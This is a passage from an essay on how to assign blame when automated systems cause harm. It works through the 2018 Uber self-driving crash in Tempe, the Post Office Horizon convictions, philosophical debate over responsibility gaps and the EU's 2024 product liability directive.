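2. **Authority.** The person was allowed and able to intervene. A supervisor who needs a director's signature to block a topic can only pass on the warning.
3. **Information.** The person knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. One complaint about a deadline may look like a customer's mistake.
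4. **Time.** The person could have understood the problem, decided and acted before the harm occurred.
5. **A reasonable demand on attention.** An ordinary, conscientious person could have kept watching closely enough under the same conditions. If the supervisor gets 300 complaints a day and only two matter, missing one of the two is weak evidence of carelessness.

A log without an override shows only that the system recorded none. Reviewers also need to check whether the supervisor intervened in another way, such as by phoning the developer.

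If one of the premises fails, the person may still be to blame for something earlier. A supervisor who had no information because they chose to ignore the inbox all day can't use that as an excuse. Investigators then have to ask the same five questions about that choice. The failed premise may also suggest that someone else is to blame, such as the manager who assigned one person 300 complaints a day.

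### What the vehicle data showed in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Uber both developed and operated the system.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from data the car recorded. The times come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

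| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each switch | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but doesn't expect her to enter its lane | Still looking down |
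| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, holds back from braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact, so the statement "the human did not intervene in time" is about as certain as a log can make it, and more certain than the five premises.

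The first two hold. Uber's procedures required safety drivers to monitor the road, keep their hands and feet close to the controls, and take over in an emergency. Vasquez could take over at any moment by braking or steering.

The premise about information also holds, although the dashcam video misled people about it. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. Tempe's police chief said soon afterward that the crash would have been hard to avoid. But when police repeated the scene at night with the same car, an officer in the driver's seat could see a person in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. NTSB investigators found that the road was much better lit than it looks in the video. The car gave Vasquez no useful warning, but she had a clear view of Herzberg from the moment its sensors detected her.

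For the time premise, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the point of impact. Stopping from 44 mph takes 2.1 seconds, which leaves a little under two seconds to react. This figure is cautious, because a car covers less ground while it brakes. Stopping takes about 70 feet, so a driver could have continued for about 170 feet, or more than 2.5 seconds, before braking hard.

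The fifth premise is the most disputed. Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that night, once for 26.5 seconds. A Hulu account in her name streamed a television show for the whole trip. But she had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times, and research cited by the NTSB consistently finds that people are very poor at watching automation for rare failures. They get worse at it as the automation improves, an effect known as automation complacency.

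Uber's records can't show how realistic it was to expect safety drivers to stay attentive. Over 11 months, managers who reviewed videos from inside the cars caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. But the company recorded only the checks that found a breach. Eighteen breaches in 20 checks would suggest that nearly every driver was using a phone, while 18 in 2,000 would suggest that most drivers managed to pay attention.

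Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which drivers reported events to Uber, but the tablet's data ruled this out by showing no interaction near the time of the crash. The records don't settle what she was looking at instead. According to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said that she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Hulu's records confirm that the show was playing, and the camera recorded her looking down, but the phone was out of the camera's view.

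### What the NTSB and the prosecutors concluded

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of protection against driver complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

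Several of Uber's choices had removed protection. Uber did not design the system to expect people to cross between crosswalks, even though it trained its drivers to watch for this. It had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfectly working sensors, this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

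TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the failures of both the system and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem". In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green argues that the NTSB's report ranks the causes inconsistently. He says it rightly describes a loss of vigilance as inevitable after so many routine trips, but then inexplicably treats the driver as the main cause and the company as a mere contributor. The objection is fair if "probable cause" means "most to blame", but the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law forbids the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Complacency also explains drifting attention better than it explains the driver's decision to stream a show, which broke the company's main rule.

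Prosecutors did have to decide about blame. The prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, to review the case. In a one-page letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether she thought that Uber had behaved acceptably, that the evidence was too weak or that the law didn't cover this kind of conduct. She also warned that the collision video probably didn't show the events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen.

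The case then went back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023) gives the date of the plea. Because of the plea, no trial tested the two accounts of the phones.

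Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, for a sum in the low millions according to the daughter (Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022)). A settlement doesn't establish fault, but Uber paid the compensation while the driver took the criminal blame. The NTSB found that Uber, the driver, the victim and the state had all contributed to the crash.

### Is anyone to blame when many people contributed?

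In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described one difficulty as the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to identify anyone responsible. At Uber, engineers decided how the system tracked people, managers removed the second person from the car, and supervisors rarely watched the videos. Each could say that someone else was supposed to catch the error.

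Thompson's own answer was that people remain personally responsible despite this. Each person's responsibility depends on what they knew and could have done. Evidence against a manager doesn't automatically reduce the driver's blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. Audit trails that record who approved a change help, because much of the problem comes from not knowing who did what.

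A second difficulty would remain even with perfect records. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases in which a machine learns from experience and causes harm. The argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it to some degree.
2. When a system keeps learning, neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control what it does.
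3. So for some of the harm such systems cause, nobody deserves blame.

The second step is probably the weakest, because people can often foresee that a system will fail without knowing how. A company that releases a chatbot without monitoring it can deserve blame for an error even if nobody could have predicted its details. Tempe is a poor example of a gap, since Uber knew that people cross roads between crosswalks. A better example would be an insurer that tested its chatbot carefully, checked its answers every week and stopped it at the first sign of a problem, but still misled three customers.

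Some philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. We hold people responsible in several ways, for instance by demanding an explanation or a change in behaviour, and not all of them require full control. The best reply is that the gap is about whether anyone deserves blame. A company that explains its error and repairs the system has done something valuable, but it hasn't shown that anyone deserved blame for the harm.

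Königs (2022) takes a more moderate position in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, arguing that those who worry about gaps should say more precisely when they occur and explain why a gap would be bad. If nobody did anything wrong, the absence of a culprit may be the correct result, as it is after a lightning strike. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that people can't coherently accept that there is a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it, because the words imply that something is missing. This shows at most that "gap" is a loaded word, since Königs could describe the same cases as harm without blame.

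A more practical worry is that companies would have less reason to be careful if nobody could be blamed. But companies can owe compensation or lose a licence without proof of blame, so a gap in one of the four kinds of responsibility needn't mean a gap in all of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue that the responsibility gap is several problems rather than one. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Better records can help when people don't know who did what, but if nobody had control, records can't change that.

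### Blaming the nearest person

Elish is concerned about the opposite error, blaming someone too easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who are blamed for an automated system's failure, despite having limited control over it, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Memex's Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, places Vasquez in this position, along with the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France plane.

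Vasquez had control of the brakes and a clear view of the road, and chose not to look, so there is some reason to blame her. Elish's idea works better as a criticism of how the company escaped blame, since the company had designed a job that people do badly and then rarely checked how they did it.

Logs can make this imbalance worse. For 39 minutes, Uber's car recorded where Vasquez was looking, to a fraction of a second. Nobody has comparable evidence about the decision to remove the second person from the car. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made one person enough and that the change let it run more test cars. Wired reports that some staff heard the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, and that Uber denies cost was a factor. An investigator who follows the best evidence will end up focusing on the driver. Investigators can guard against this by listing the people who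 shaped the situation before opening the logs, then looking for evidence about each of them.

### When one side holds the records

In Tempe, everyone depended on the company under investigation to interpret the main evidence. The driving software was Uber's own, so investigators needed Uber to share its findings, as Sumwalt told Wired. One manager phoned the police to warn that the company would not be entirely forthcoming, while an NTSB investigator praised its cooperation. Both may have been sincere, but neither view proves whether the data were right. Independent records are better evidence. Volvo's control units recorded much of the same information about the car's movements, and the NTSB found that the two sets agreed. The police also took custody of the camera's memory card, and Hulu provided the viewing record.

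British courts had no such check in the cases against subpostmasters, the people who run local post offices. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, was not AI. It sometimes showed that money was missing from a branch when it wasn't, and prosecutors used its figures as evidence of theft. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon evidence. That is more than 50 a year, compared with about 8 a year in the 11 years before. Such a large increase after a change of software should have raised the question of whether more subpostmasters were committing crimes or the software was reporting losses that hadn't happened.

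Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court to show that the computer was working properly, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. After Parliament repealed the section, courts went back to presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster could in theory challenge this presumption, but the evidence of faults was in records that the Post Office and its supplier held. To get those records, the subpostmaster first had to give a reason for doubting the system.

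IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), which the Ministry of Justice had requested, treats disclosure as central to a fair trial. An act of Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions on 24 May 2024, but the presumption in England and Wales that computers work correctly has taken longer to change. In January 2025, the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on that presumption. The ministry was considering whether to keep it in general but exempt certain kinds of digital evidence from it. It worried that cases would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, which is a reasonable concern about breathalysers but less so about complex accounting software.

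The consultation has closed. The public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, and the presumption was still in force when *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, later called for urgent reform. The article also cites reports of a cover-up in the courts service, where a software bug had caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or hidden from view.

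### The EU's new rules on product liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) favours the person without the records by making manufacturers liable for defective products without requiring proof that they were careless. It explicitly counts software as a product. Member states have to write the directive into their own law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, so older products stay under the previous rules.

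Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are excluded. The insurer's customer has lost money but suffered none of these harms, so the customer has to rely on contract law or other national rules.

Suppose instead that an app recommends a dose of insulin, and the user collapses from low blood sugar. The user has to prove three things: that the app was defective, that harm occurred, and that the defect caused it. The developer holds most of the evidence, so the directive provides for the following steps:

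1. The user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the dose and a hospital report.
2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as logs and the version history. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
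3. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the app was defective. It does the same if the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect, as low blood sugar is of an excessive dose.
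5. If the developer discloses everything and the matter is still excessively difficult to prove, for instance because of technical complexity, the user only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
6. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. A log showing that the user typed in a blood sugar reading of 18 instead of 8 might be enough.

According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Defective by design*, the right to disclosure is the directive's most significant innovation, because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than injured people do.

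The directive also deals with the problem of many hands in compensation claims. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party also contributed to the harm. If a crash like the one in Tempe happened under these rules, the victim's family could claim in full from the manufacturer of a defective driving system, even if a safety driver had been watching television. The court could reduce the amount if the victim was partly at fault. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by their later software updates.

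Injured people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation generally ends after ten years. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so a developer could lawfully delete a log long before someone sues. It is unclear what happens then, because a defendant must disclose only evidence at its disposal, which would no longer include the log. Companies might therefore be tempted to keep as little as possible, but this would be risky because the injured person could still win by showing that a defect was likely, and the company would have no evidence to rebut it.

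### A presumption doesn't find the missing fact

When a record is missing, a court still has to decide the case. A presumption can determine which side loses, but it doesn't establish what happened. Suppose 100 people claim that an app injured them, all the logs are gone, and the app was defective in 60 of the cases, but nobody can tell which 60. If courts presume a defect and the developer has no evidence to rebut it, all 100 people receive compensation, 40 of them wrongly. If courts presume that the app worked, 60 injured people get nothing.

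The choice between the rules depends on which error is worse and who could have prevented the gap in the records. An app developer can keep logs much more easily than a patient can, and it can spread the cost of 40 mistaken payments over all its customers. In the Horizon cases, the presumption worked against the people who had no access to the records, and an error resulted in a criminal conviction. Both were reasons to use the opposite rule.

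Engineers should therefore not treat a court's presumption of a defect as a finding about what went wrong. A developer that loses a case over the insulin app because it failed to produce its logs still doesn't know whether to change the dosing formula, the data feed or the screen where users type their readings. Anyone who counts defects across court cases should also separate those that claimants proved from those that courts presumed.

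### When records can go most of the way

There is a good case that records can settle more than all this suggests. Most disputes about responsibility in organisations are about whether someone had a certain task, received a warning or approved a risk, rather than about philosophical questions. An organisation can record tasks, warnings and approvals before anything goes wrong.

Suppose the insurer had a written rule that required the complaints supervisor to block a topic after two complaints about it within an hour. The supervisor had acknowledged the rule, had the access rights to block topics, and had practised doing so in March. The log shows that the supervisor opened the second complaint at 10:20 on Monday, closed it as "customer error", and had only four other complaints to read that morning. The supervisor then failed in a clear duty, and some blame is fair unless there was an unusual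 reason.

In Tempe, such records were partly missing. Uber taught safety drivers about the ban on phones in their first week and included it in a policy booklet, but didn't have them sign it individually. One recorded warning came from Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division. Five days before the crash, he emailed executives and lawyers to urge them to put a second person back in each car and cut the size of the fleet, according to Wired. The email is evidence that someone at Uber had raised the risk, but without a recorded reply, it doesn't show who read it or what they decided. After the crash, Uber had drivers sign the phone policy and installed cameras that alert both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. With those records, investigators of a later crash could also have asked what the supervisor did after each alert.

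Records made for this purpose should cover each of the premises, for managers as well as for the person at the controls:

| Premise | What to record beforehand or at the time | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Who had which task during which hours, and that person's acknowledgement | Whether it was fair to give one person this task |
| Authority | Access rights, the power to stop without asking, and the latest drill | Whether people were afraid to use that power |
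| Information | The warning exactly as it appeared, who opened it and when, and any reply | Whether a reasonable person would have understood it |
| Time | When the warning arrived, when the harm occurred, and how long a stop takes | How quickly someone should have decided |
| Attention | Length of shift, number of alerts and false alarms, other tasks, and every spot-check, including those that found nothing | How much vigilance an employer may demand |

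A manager who approves a risk should also record the known objections, because otherwise investigators can't tell whether the manager had heard of them.

An organisation can also misuse such records to protect itself, by having the most junior person sign for a task that nobody could do. This makes Elish's crumple zone a deliberate policy. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they do. This is plausible for compensation, since contracts work that way, but much less plausible for blame, because a signature can't make someone guilty of an error that no reasonable effort would have caught.

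The logs can help show that a task was impossible. If the insurer has one employee sign for checking all 1,000 of the chatbot's overnight answers in an eight-hour shift, the employee has about 29 seconds for each, including looking up the deadline in the policy. If the employee misses a wrong deadline, the records show that the employee accepted the duty and had the answer on the screen. They also give the insurer's auditor a reason to question whoever designed the shift.
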